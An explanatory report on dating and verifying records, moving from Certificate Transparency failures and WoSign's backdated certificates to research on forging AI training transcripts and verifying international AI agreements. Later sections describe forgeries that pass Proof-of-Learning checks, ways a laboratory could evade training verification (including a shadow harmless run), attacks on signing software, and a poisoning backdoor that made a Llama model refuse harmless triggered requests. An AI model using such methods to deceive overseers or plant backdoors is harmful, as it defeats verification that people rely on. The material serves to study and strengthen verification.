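Logs have failed several times without anyone attacking them. In June 2021 outsiders noticed that Yeti 2022, a Certificate Transparency log run by DigiCert, had signed a root that didn't match its entries. One bit in one hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware error and possibly because of a cosmic ray.

In the earlier toy tree, this would be like Wednesday's hash changing from 58 to 59 in the operator's computer. The operator would calculate and sign a root of 52. An inspector who hashed Wednesday's genuine record would get 58 and a root of 31, and could easily conclude that somebody had swapped the record. DigiCert couldn't correct the hash without signing a second root for the same entries, which is what a dishonest operator does in a split view. Nobody could find a certificate to match the wrong hash either, so DigiCert had to set up a replacement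 log.

The flipped bit ruled out an edited record. An edit changes about half of the 256 bits in a hash, and the chance that it changes exactly one is 256 in 2<sup>256</sup>, or one in 2<sup>248</sup>. But an operator could also flip a bit on purpose. A state that wanted to get rid of an inconvenient log could spoil it this way and blame the hardware, and the log would look the same as it would after a real fault.

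Google's Aviator log failed in a milder way in November 2016. During a backlog, it took longer than the promised 24 hours to add some certificates to its tree, and Google froze the log. An operator deliberately holding entries back would have broken the same promise.

Accidents can create two versions of one record. WoSign (2016), an incident report, describes how the company's system sent a certificate request to one signing server, got no response and tried another. Both servers then signed, producing two certificates with the same serial number but different start times. The customer installed the first, while WoSign's database kept the second, which was the only one WoSign later published in a public log. WoSign found 16 such pairs, with start times between 1 and 204 seconds apart. For each pair, someone comparing the log with the customer's website would have seen two conflicting records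 of the same certificate.

Verification software can also fail. The sigstore-go library checks signatures made with Sigstore, a system for signing software and recording the signatures in public logs. A flaw that became known in 2026 let one compromised log count as several, so that it could meet a user's requirement for entries from three logs by itself. Raising the quorum does not fix this kind of error, because quorum formulas work only if the checker counts different witnesses. Someone might deliberately write a similar flaw into the inspectors' software as a back door.

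Because accidents like these happen, an agreement cannot treat every mismatch as cheating. It also cannot accept every claim of an accident, since the laboratory could then excuse any mismatch. It would help if the laboratory sent each hash to several separately run logs, because the same hardware error is unlikely to affect the same entry in all of them.

### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

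Certificate authorities once signed website certificates using SHA-1, an older hash function. As it grew weaker, the industry's rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Firefox and Chrome enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day. But the authority fills in the start date itself, and Mozilla's 2016 report *WoSign and StartCom* points out that nothing in the cryptography ties this date to the real one. An authority could sign a certificate in March 2016 with a start date in December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

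Some companies, particularly in card payments, still needed SHA-1 certificates because their old equipment couldn't handle the newer SHA-256. The payment processor Worldpay went through a public process in February 2016 to get eight of them, and the browser makers reluctantly agreed.

Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates from WoSign with start dates on Sunday, 20 December 2015, China time. WoSign had made them with a template that its staff seemed to use by hand, almost always on Chinese working days. Mozilla counted 939 certificates from this template, of which only 66 had Sunday dates. Four of those were from a Sunday when people in China were at work, and the rest were the 62 suspicious certificates. The start times on the template's other certificates fell within office hours, with a visible lunch break, while those on the 62 were scattered across all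 24 hours.

These patterns are circumstantial, but six of the certificates contained proof of backdating. They were "extended validation" certificates, a stricter type that Chrome treated specially only if they included receipts from public logs. A receipt is the log's dated promise described earlier, and the authority must obtain it before signing the finished certificate. Three of the six had receipts from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016, so WoSign must have signed them after the ban began. The other three had receipts from 31 December, which proved backdating but not a breach of the ban. The receipts were all dated at least ten days after the certificate's start date, and one was dated 28 days after. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this type with receipts, and the gap was no more than 51 hours in all the others.

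Like the share prices in the laboratory's log, the receipts gave an earliest possible date. A forger would normally leave out such evidence, but these customers needed the receipts for Chrome.

The order of entries in WoSign's own log also suggested backdating. A September 2016 version of Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016) reported that the start dates rose roughly in sequence up to an entry from 31 December 2015, which was followed by 64 certificates dated 20 December. Entry order may have been less reliable evidence here than in a log that grows day by day. WoSign reported uploading all 101,485 of its 2015 certificates to public logs, and if it did this in bulk, the order came from its database and not from the day it made each certificate. A later version of the page omits the argument about entry order.

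Some of the 62 certificates also had a matching SHA-256 certificate. One website got a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December and a SHA-256 certificate dated 5 January, but the log issued their receipts only 17 seconds apart. The simplest explanation is that WoSign made both on 5 January.

### Two authorities with one owner

The case of Tyro, an Australian payment processor, most clearly linked the dates to a motive. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate was due to expire on 7 June 2016, and in May its usual supplier, GeoTrust, issued a SHA-256 replacement. On 8 June a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in a public log, with a start date of 20 December 2015. It came from StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority that Tyro had not used before. StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade on 20 December.

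Mozilla thought it more plausible that Tyro had run out of time in May or June and that StartCom had backdated a certificate for it. The alternative was that Tyro had ordered the certificate six months early from an unfamiliar supplier that was closed at the time, then left it unused until the day the old one expired.

It also concluded that StartCom was no longer a separate organisation. Israeli company records showed that WoSign had owned all of it since 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Seven weeks later, StartCom's certificates began to have serial numbers with a pattern that Mozilla had otherwise seen only in WoSign's. At the same time, the days on which StartCom issued the fewest certificates shifted from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

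WoSign had not disclosed its purchase of StartCom and denied it when asked. For anyone choosing witnesses, this hidden ownership matters as much as the false dates. An inspector who wanted signatures from two authorities in two countries could have picked WoSign and StartCom without knowing that one company controlled both.

### Denial, admission and penalties

In June 2016, researchers at the security company Computest found the first sign of trouble, which looked like a software fault at the time. While testing an automatic service run by StartCom, they changed one setting and obtained two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated 20 December 2015. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, said that nobody else had received such certificates. The SSL Store, a reseller, said in its blog post *WoSign Mis-Issued SHA-1 SSL Certificates* that it saw no evidence that WoSign was evading the rules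 on purpose.

By September there was a list of 64 suspicious certificates. WoSign spent almost a week checking them and conceded that eight were improper:

| Certificates | WoSign's explanation in September 2016 |
|---|---|
| 6 | A bug published SHA-1 versions of old orders that the system should have replaced with SHA-256 |
| 2 | A bug in the automatic service let Computest obtain them |
| 9 | Normal certificates, issued before the deadline |
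| 47 | Normal orders from 2015, whose customers came back for a SHA-256 certificate months later |

The report also quoted an email that Wang sent on 30 December 2015, ordering staff to stop using SHA-1 that night with "NO EXCEPTION!"

In October WoSign admitted that it had backdated 64 certificates, which matches Mozilla's 62 plus the two for Tyro. Coclin writes in *Trust on the Public Web* that WoSign admitted this only after Mozilla had found forensic evidence. WoSign now said that it had built a route for issuing such certificates and used it deliberately, but that bugs had also triggered the route by mistake. Its September explanation about bugs was therefore partly true, which must have made its denial harder to dismiss. Whalley (2016) reported in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Google had concluded WoSign broke the rules "knowingly and intentionally".

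The penalties cost WoSign and StartCom their status as trusted authorities in the main browsers. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company with a start date after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also blocked the backdated certificates and stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young in Hong Kong, whose auditors had missed several of the problems. Coclin reports that Apple stopped trusting one of WoSign's signing certificates. *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) announced that Mozilla would remove both companies' root certificates from the browser in January 2018.

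Firefox's cut-off depended on the same date field that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla knew this and relied on deterrence, threatening to revoke every certificate from both companies immediately and permanently if anyone found more backdating. Chrome was stricter, accepting older certificates only if they met its rules on public logs or belonged to known customers. Without a widely used public log, no one can verify a certificate's dates, so browser makers could not reliably separate old certificates from backdated ones, and many websites stopped working properly (Ristic, 2017).

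### Why outsiders could catch WoSign

The proof came from receipts that WoSign could not alter because other organisations had signed and dated them, but it covered only six of the 62 certificates. For most of the rest, Mozilla relied on WoSign's carelessness in using a single date that fell on a Sunday. A more careful forger would have spread the dates over December's working days and kept the times within office hours. The investigators could also compare the suspicious certificates with thousands of ordinary ones, whereas inspectors who see only a few sampled records from a laboratory have much less to compare.

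WoSign's own records were unreliable. In a separate incident, it listed 72 certificates that its system had checked incorrectly. A customer then pointed out that his certificate was missing, and Wang conceded that the system had never recorded the detail needed to compile the list. WoSign also told Mozilla that few auditors could have found the fault because it was too technical. A hash stored outside the company wouldn't have supplied the missing detail, but it would have stopped WoSign from altering its records afterwards undetected.

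WoSign, the company responsible, was not found by Mozilla or Google to have backdated certificates on the Chinese government's orders. WoSign did cite its obligations as a licensed Chinese authority to explain a separate issue, saying it had to cooperate with domestic browsers by issuing test certificates that used a Chinese algorithm. Mozilla was sceptical, and noted that industry rules allow an authority to break them where local law requires it, if the authority discloses this.

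Unlike WoSign, a government could have ordered domestic logs to issue receipts with false dates and domestic browsers to accept them, but it could not have changed the dates in Google's log. Mozilla's proposed conditions for readmitting the two companies reflect the same concern. The conditions would have required the companies to put every certificate in at least one Google log and one other log that neither company controlled.

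### False signing dates on Windows drivers

Forged dates can go unnoticed for much longer when no outside party keeps a record. Drivers, the programs that control hardware, have extensive power over a computer. Microsoft tightened its signing rules for Windows drivers in the mid-2010s but exempted some older ones so that existing equipment would keep working.

In July 2023 the security company Cisco Talos reported that attackers were putting false signing dates on new, malicious drivers to exploit this exception. Microsoft then blocked the certificates involved. As with WoSign, a deadline gave signers a reason to backdate, and the software enforcing it accepted a date that the signer could choose. But driver signatures had no equivalent of Certificate Transparency, so Windows had no outside receipt to compare with the claimed date, and investigators had to discover the fraud by studying the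 malicious drivers and the tools behind them.

Requiring a receipt from the start would have closed the gap, but adding the requirement later is difficult. Legitimate drivers from before the change also lack receipts, so Microsoft would have had to break old equipment or keep trusting unsupported dates. The inspectors would similarly have to reject the laboratory's records from before it began sending out hashes, or trust their dates without support.

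### Kazakhstan's root certificate

States have done more with certificate systems than WoSign did, though they have falsified identity rather than time. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told their customers to install a state-issued root certificate. A browser accepts any certificate issued under an installed root, so equipment on the network could impersonate a foreign website, decrypt and read what the user sent, and pass it on to the real site.

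Researchers from the Censored Planet project observed equipment in Kazakhstan intercepting connections to at least 37 domains, including some belonging to Google and Facebook. The government suspended the scheme in August, and Apple, Google and Mozilla then blocked the certificate in their browsers.

The episode shows that a state can impersonate websites to people on its territory, but there is no report that Kazakhstan falsified any dates. For timestamps, the main danger is that a visiting inspector looks up a log's root or a block's hash on an ordinary website and the state changes the value in transit. The state could not forge a log's checkpoint this way if the inspector had brought the log's public key from abroad, because a checkpoint has its own signature that doesn't depend on the web certificate.

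### Russia's state authority

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development launched a state root certificate in March 2022, after the certificate authorities DigiCert and Thawte began dropping Russian customers under sanctions, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState. Seven Russian banks have moved to a certificate authority* (2026). No major international browser trusts this root, so the ministry asks people to install it themselves and says this is safe.

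Mediazona points out that Russia also has inspection equipment inside its internet providers' networks, and name servers that can send a user to a different computer from the one they asked for. Together with an installed root, these would allow the kind of interception that happened in Kazakhstan, but Mediazona doesn't report a case in which Russia used the root to impersonate a site.

The Russian internet company Yandex makes a browser that accepts the state's certificates, and runs its own public log for them. But Yandex and the ministry answer to the same government, so the two count as one party under the threat model described at the start. The government could order Yandex to backdate a receipt or present a split view, but there is no known case of either.

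The closest thing to documented backdating by a state is still the case of the Moscow anti-doping database, in which arbitrators blamed the Russian authorities. The files and computer clocks were under Russian control, and no timestamping service or witnessed log was involved. No state is known to have forged a date that an independent foreign party had already recorded.

### Losing foreign services under sanctions

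A state does not have to reject foreign witnesses to end up without them. Mediazona traced how Russian banks lost one foreign certificate authority after another:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | After DigiCert and Thawte began dropping sanctioned customers, the banks moved to GlobalSign |
| June 2026 | GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies, which moved to HARICA, a Greek academic authority |
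| July 2026 | HARICA refused to revoke their certificates, but on 27 July a Greek supervisory body appeared to confirm that the revocation had taken place |
| By 31 July 2026 | The companies had moved to TrustAsia in China |
| Early August 2026 | Seven major banks, including Sber and VTB, were using certificates from the Russian ministry |

The last move was partial. T-Bank, for example, used the state's certificate for its older web address but kept a certificate from the American authority Let's Encrypt for its newer one. Mediazona does not explain why the banks left TrustAsia within days.

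HARICA had argued that its certificates identify only a domain, and that it was not competent to decide whether sanctions applied. That argument did not protect the banks for long. The Greek body that supervises services under eIDAS, the European regulation that also governs qualified timestamps, referred the case to the national financial sanctions unit. A European timestamping authority that served a sanctioned laboratory could come under the same pressure.

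Losing a timestamping service does less damage to old records than to new ones. A hash printed in a newspaper in 2027 stays in the library whatever happens to the laboratory's account, and cosignatures and Bitcoin proofs that the laboratory has already saved also survive. If sanctions took effect in 2028, however, its daily records might have no foreign timestamps from then on. The laboratory could then blame the sanctions for gaps it had created itself, and inspectors would struggle to tell which gaps those were.

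Witness networks are particularly exposed to sanctions because witnesses know whose log they are signing. In the earlier example, five of the 16 witnesses are under the laboratory's government, and the quorum is 11. If six of the honest witnesses were in countries that impose sanctions and had to stop signing, only ten witnesses would be left and the log would stall. The two governments could lower the quorum to ten, but the log would then need all five government witnesses to run. The quorum must stay above five to stop the government from backdating on its own, so the five remaining honest witnesses could not keep the log going without the government's cooperation.

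Bitcoin anchoring is harder to cut off, because the laboratory could submit its hashes to a calendar server through an intermediary or pay for its own Bitcoin transaction. Sanctioned Russian banks have had some success with cruder disguises. After Apple removed their apps in 2022, the banks brought them back as games and coupon trackers under the names of individual developers. If an agreement expected the laboratory to use foreign services, it would do better to exempt those services from sanctions openly, because inspectors need to know which proofs to expect and who submitted them.

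## Experiments on forging AI training records

A laboratory's training records may be false even if every hash reaches foreign witnesses on time. Suppose that on 3 March 2027 the engineers train their model on stolen military documents, write a log that lists only news articles, and send its hash to the witnesses that evening. The date is genuine, and in 2030 the log will match its hash. To find the lie, inspectors have to compare the log with the model itself. Since 2021 researchers have developed tests for this, and other researchers have forged records that pass them.

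### Matching a transcript to a model

A language model consists largely of a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer takes a batch of text, works out how to change the weights so that the model predicts that text better, and moves them a little in that direction. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. Developers routinely save a copy of the weights at regular intervals.

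A training transcript contains the data in order of use, the code and settings, and these saved models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the task of checking a transcript. With high probability, a developer who names the dataset that really produced a model should pass the verifier's tests, and one who names a different dataset should fail, even after spending a lot of computing power on the forgery. A harder version, which Shavit had defined earlier, also requires the verifier to check the settings.

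The inspectors could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. The weights would also come out slightly different, because the hardware introduces small random errors. Any test based on retraining therefore has to tolerate small differences, which forgers can exploit.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to settle disputes over stolen models. During training, the owner saves the model every *k* steps and records which data was used, along with hashes of it. A verifier loads one saved model, repeats the next *k* steps, and accepts them if the result is close enough to the next saved model. To save work, the verifier repeats only the few intervals with the largest changes in each pass through the data, because honest changes tend to be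 small. Jia and colleagues also suggested timestamping the record or publishing it in a public ledger, so that a thief could not claim to have published it first.

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice*, argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history takes at least as much computation as training the model. Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described a way to forge a history with less computation. The forger invents the intermediate models first, then makes small changes to the data until training on it turns each invented model into something close to the next.

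In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that one version of this attack failed and that another worked only if the verifier chose loose settings. But the team, which included all seven inventors of Proof-of-Learning, then found a forgery that requires no training and much less computation.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and ends at 10, and the verifier tolerates an error of 0.05. The forger lists 1,001 saved models with weights of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and claims a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier retrains the model with weight 3.00, the weight hardly moves at that learning rate. The next model in the transcript has a weight of 3.01, which is within the tolerance, so the step passes. The forger can list random training data because the data has almost no effect.

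Fang and colleagues forged training transcripts for two small image-recognition models, and the forgeries passed even when the verifier checked every step. A second forgery passed a verifier that checked only the five largest changes in each pass through the data, because the forger carried out five large steps honestly and made up the rest.

Scaling the tolerance to the size of the change stops the first forgery. In the example, the retrained weight barely changes, so the verifier would tolerate almost no error and reject the 3.01. Fang and colleagues report that a tolerance of this kind stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop new ones, and concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how training works. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026) still judged Proof-of-Learning not robust enough to give sufficient guarantees.

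The forger in these papers is a thief who has the finished model but not its training history and wants to spend less than the original training cost. A laboratory forging its own records is a stronger forger because it has the real history and can afford to spend more. Choi and colleagues set out to stop this second kind of forger.

### Testing what a model has just learned

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They saved the model every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run, which divided the data into 18 segments.

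They found that the model briefly memorised the text it had just seen. Its loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts the words. For a passage *d* and a saved model *W*, they define

memorisation = average loss of *W* on unseen text − loss of *W* on *d*.

Suppose the sixth saved model has an average loss of 3.20 on unseen text and 3.15 on text from the sixth segment. Its memorisation of that segment is the difference, 0.05. The fifth saved model had not yet trained on the sixth segment, so its memorisation of that segment should be about zero. In the experiments, average memorisation of a segment peaked in the model saved immediately after training on it and then faded. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to one billion parameters, and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

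Inspectors can use this to check whether each saved model learned from the data listed for it, and they need to test only about 1% of the passages in each segment. An invented model, like the one with weight 3.01, would not show the peak.

Inspectors can also estimate how much of the listed data the laboratory skipped. For each passage, they calculate how much memorisation rose between the models saved before and after its segment. They then find the cut-off below which 10% of unseen passages fall. Suppose only 1% of passages that the model trained on fall below it. If the laboratory skipped half of a segment, then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of the segment's passages would fall below the cut-off. Dividing by 10% gives 0.55, so the inspectors would conclude that the laboratory skipped at most about 55%. A high figure doesn't prove that the laboratory skipped anything, but inspectors can use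 it to choose which segment to retrain.

### A random seed made from the data

A forger might choose a convenient starting point for the weights, or design data that pushes them in a chosen direction. To prevent both, Choi and colleagues derive the random choices in training from a hash of the dataset:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d<sub>a</sub>*) ∘ *r*).

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>a</sub>* are the documents, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The developer chooses *r*, a 32-bit number, and can change it to run several experiments on the same data. A public algorithm turns the seed *s* into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

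If the laboratory changes one letter in one document, it gets a different seed, unrelated starting weights and a new document order. It can't tailor a document to the weights the model will have when training reaches that document, because those weights depend on the finished dataset. The inspectors can recalculate the seed from the document hashes alone.

To check the order, a verifier can take 100 passages from a listed segment and count how many show a larger rise in memorisation than the median for all the training data. If the order is false, about 50 should. The probability of getting 80 or more by chance is less than one in a billion.

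Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that nobody can find a second dataset and seed that lead to the same model. Their method also requires the developer to have each dataset before training on it. That rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts and so generates some of its data during training.

### Which forgeries the tests caught

The team simulated four kinds of forgery on GPT-2:

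| Forgery | Simulation | Evidence of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two training runs | The transcript switched to another run after the ninth saved model | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments after it |
| Smoothing over the jump | Blended models replaced real ones after the fifth saved model | No peak in memorisation for the listed data |
| Skipping listed data | The model trained without 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | A higher estimate of skipped data |
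| Adding undeclared data | One segment contained 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code | An unusually large change in the weights, and a different result on retraining |

The new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. The inspectors calculate losses for the equivalent of four samples, each containing 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. Retraining on one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

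Undeclared data is the hardest case. The memorisation test can't detect it because the inspectors don't know which text to test. If the laboratory adds data throughout the run, the inspectors will probably find some of it by retraining a few random segments. But if the laboratory adds a modest amount to only a few segments, the change in the weights may not stand out. If five of a run's 1,000 segments contain undeclared data and the inspectors retrain 20 at random, they have about a one in ten chance of picking any of the five. The laboratory could also skip some listed text in those segments to keep the change in the weights at its normal size, though the memorisation test would reveal it if too much were skipped.

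Small additions can matter a lot if they create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) point out that the method of Choi and colleagues misses backdoors. In one experiment, Seddik and colleagues poisoned a tenth of a training batch for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The model then refused an average of 56% of harmless requests containing the trigger, though the rate varied widely between trials. After clean training, it refused 0.2%.

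The proposed remedy is for an auditor to check every training step by retraining only the model's last layers, which takes about a third as long as the step itself. The experiments used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The auditor would catch a backdoor when it is inserted, but would need access to the data and weights throughout training. A laboratory that expects foreign inspectors to steal its data and weights could hardly give them this access.

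### A signed record of every update

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, described software that checks training while it happens, without showing the verifier the data. The software runs on the trainer's own computers and does the following at every training step, or update:

1. Before the update, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the data, and the optimiser state (the running figures that the training program uses to adjust its steps).
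2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It hashes these together with the previous record and uses the result to decide, at random, whether to check this update. In the main tests it checked 1% of updates.
4. If it checks the update, it repeats the declared calculation and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and switches to a new signing key.

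The records form a chain like the one Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991, and a verifier can check the chain without retraining anything. Liu and Sharma call the chain a "witness", meaning a certificate that the trainer's computers produce, whereas a transparency log's witness is an outside party.

The software fingerprints the weights by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix and hashing the result. This is fast enough to do at every update. To change the weights without changing the fingerprint, a forger has to change many of them at once, so the change is easier to catch by checking individual weights.

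Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to about two billion parameters. At the largest size, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They replaced, added and removed training text. On a 100-million-parameter model, they also altered weights at random and used an optimisation program to look for harmful changes that would leave the fingerprint intact. The system detected nearly all the data attacks that earlier research suggests are large enough to poison a model, and the fingerprint exposed every optimisation result that Liu and Sharma plotted. It also caught added data, which the memorisation test cannot detect.

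However, they spread the data attacks evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. If the software checks one update in 100 and a check always exposes a false update, then *k* false updates all escape detection with probability 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. Detection becomes more likely than not at 69 false updates and 99% likely at 459. A laboratory that put all its undeclared data into ten updates would escape detection about nine times in ten. In the GPT-2 run described earlier, ten updates covered almost five million tokens. Checking more updates would reduce this risk but slow down training.

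### Trusting software on a state's computers

The system depends on the trainer being unable to break the software that signs the records. In their security proof, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure way to show that the software ran correctly. For speed, their practical version instead uses an obfuscated program, which is hard to analyse and has its secrets hidden inside. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, copy out its code, or alter it without invalidating the chain. They describe their protection of the surrounding Python code as "best-effort".

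The assumption is reasonable for Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard of research results, where a cheat has little to gain. It is far too optimistic for a state, which owns the computers, employs some of the world's best hackers and can study the program for years. If the laboratory's government extracts the signing secrets before March 2027, it can produce a valid-looking chain for a training run that never took place. The experiments tested attacks on the data and the weights, but not on the obfuscated program.

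A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust this software. It shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the input data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, describes ZkAudit, a design that also fits well with timestamping. The developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them with further proofs.

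The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with ten million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their largest model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* says zero-knowledge proofs of training are too computationally demanding to be practical for model developers.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that requires less computation. It covers only a property of the finished model, so the computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this idea to a language model's score on chosen texts. The inspectors could use it to confirm how well the laboratory's model performs, but not whether the log lists the data that the model learned from.

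### Forging during training or years later

None of these experiments compared a forgery made during training with one made years later, so the value of an early commitment has to be inferred from how the forgeries worked.

Suppose the laboratory does not commit to a training transcript in 2027 and learns in 2030 that the inspectors are looking for military documents. It can then write a false transcript, run every published test on it and revise it until it passes, even if this takes more computing power than the original training.

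If the laboratory must send out hashes of its data and saved models every evening, it has to forge any false data or models that same day, before it knows what the inspectors will ask to see. Fang and colleagues note that committing to the data forces a forger to create all of it before submitting the transcript, not just the parts the verifier later asks to see. One of their forgeries worked because the forger knew which five steps the verifier would check. The inspectors can prevent this by choosing segments at random after they have received the hashes.

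A forger who commits to fake records in 2027 also needs them to pass tests invented later. In 2022, a forger could have made up a smooth series of saved models without knowing about the memorisation test that Choi and colleagues published in 2023. If the forger had committed to those models in 2022, the test could have exposed them. Without a commitment, the forger could have read the paper and then briefly trained each fake model on the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce the expected peak in memorisation, although it might also cause suspicious jumps in the weights.

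Early delivery would also make Liu and Sharma's system safer. The software can send each record to the verifier as soon as it is signed, and the verifier's own clock then shows when the record arrived. A government that breaks the software in 2030 can't change the chain that the inspectors received in 2027. The software would therefore have to withstand attack only until the end of the training run, though a state could start working on an attack long before then.

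The largest model in these experiments had about two billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models have. Memorisation became clearer as models grew, which is encouraging, but Choi and colleagues tested this trend only up to one billion parameters. At a much larger scale, hardware errors could force inspectors to accept a wider tolerance, and inspectors might not have enough chips to repeat even a single segment.

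Commitments make forgery harder, but they can't stop a laboratory able to forge records during training. The laboratory could train a second, harmless model alongside the real one and submit only the harmless model's records. Those records would pass every test described here because that training really took place.

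## Proposals for committing AI records to foreign verifiers

A laboratory that commits to its records every evening can send the hashes to a newspaper, a witnessed log or a blockchain. Since 2023, researchers have also proposed sending them to a rival government, which would later use them to check the records. None of these designs has been deployed.

### Fingerprints saved by the chips

This line of work began with Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a large language model. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check that a rival had not broken agreed rules on training such models. The method has five steps:

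1. At random moments, control software built into each AI chip briefly stops the chip and copies the model weights in its memory.
2. The software hashes the copy, which the laboratory keeps.
3. The chip either stores the hash in memory that only this software can change, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses the server, it cannot resume work until the server acknowledges the hash.
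4. The laboratory sends the verifier hashes of the training transcript that it says produced those weights.
5. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, collect any stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A secure computing facility then tests the transcript against the weights.

The moments have to be random, or the laboratory could load a harmless model just before each copy.

The choice in step 3 affects how well the verifier can date the hash. If the hash stays on the chip until an inspection, its date depends on hardware the laboratory holds. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat the chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. If the chip sends the hash to the server, the verifier dates it with its own clock, but could then halt the laboratory's training by withholding acknowledgements.

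Shavit also suggests that the laboratory commit to a hash of its data and settings before training starts. The chip would log this hash before any hash of the weights, which would prove that the commitment came first. Both this method and the seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the data would stop the laboratory from tailoring its records to the weights, but they are hard to apply to reinforcement learning.

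Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, and a forbidden training run would occupy 314 of them for a year. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance (0.00314 × 0.95) of exposing the run. Inspecting 771 chips over the year raises that chance to 90%. Shavit estimated that catching runs of this size in a world with ten million faster chips would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

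### How ready the technology is

Shavit called the proposal a high-level design and left several problems unsolved, including how to trust the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that individual researchers on small budgets have broken security features in hardware from leading companies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

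Baker and colleagues include AI chips as one of six layers of verification. The chips would sign certificates for their work and keep a count of them, so that the laboratory could not quietly delete one. Two more layers use separate devices: network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The last three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

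They also mention a way to date the work itself. The verifier supplies an unpredictable value that the laboratory has to use in a calculation, which proves that the result came after the value. If the laboratory also shares intermediate results often, the verifier knows that each existed by the time it arrived. Engineers could paste share prices into an old log, but they could not add the verifier's value to a finished calculation without redoing it.

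*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses more on what governments could do soon. It rates a registry of training transcripts as highly feasible within a year, and re-running parts of the training as moderately feasible within one to five years. But if only the laboratory holds the registry, no outsider can confirm when the entries were made. The laboratory could rewrite them as freely as WoSign could rewrite its database, unless it had already sent hashes of the entries abroad.

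One of the measures they find most promising is for data centres to connect their chips in small groups, for example of 128, with links between the groups too slow to train a large model across them efficiently. Inspectors and cameras could check the wiring, and the measure would not need dated records.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs simple, purpose-built devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks.

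All three teams expect the stronger technical methods to take years, but they suggest different substitutes in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors more access to data centres. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, and warn that states will probably be able to get around the chips and devices until research advances. Hashing a record and sending it abroad needs no new technology, but it is hard to make sure that the hashes cover what the chips actually did.

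### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid relying on the AI chips by hashing data on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their design works as follows:

1. Data from outside arrives encrypted. A gateway decrypts it and passes it through a hashing device on its way to the AI chips. Outgoing data takes the same route in reverse.
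2. The device divides the data into groups of an agreed size and hashes each group.
3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, through a dedicated optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre diverts some of the light to the laboratory, so both sides receive the hashes at practically the same time and can date them with their own clocks.
4. The laboratory stores the data and notes which requests and answers each hash covers.
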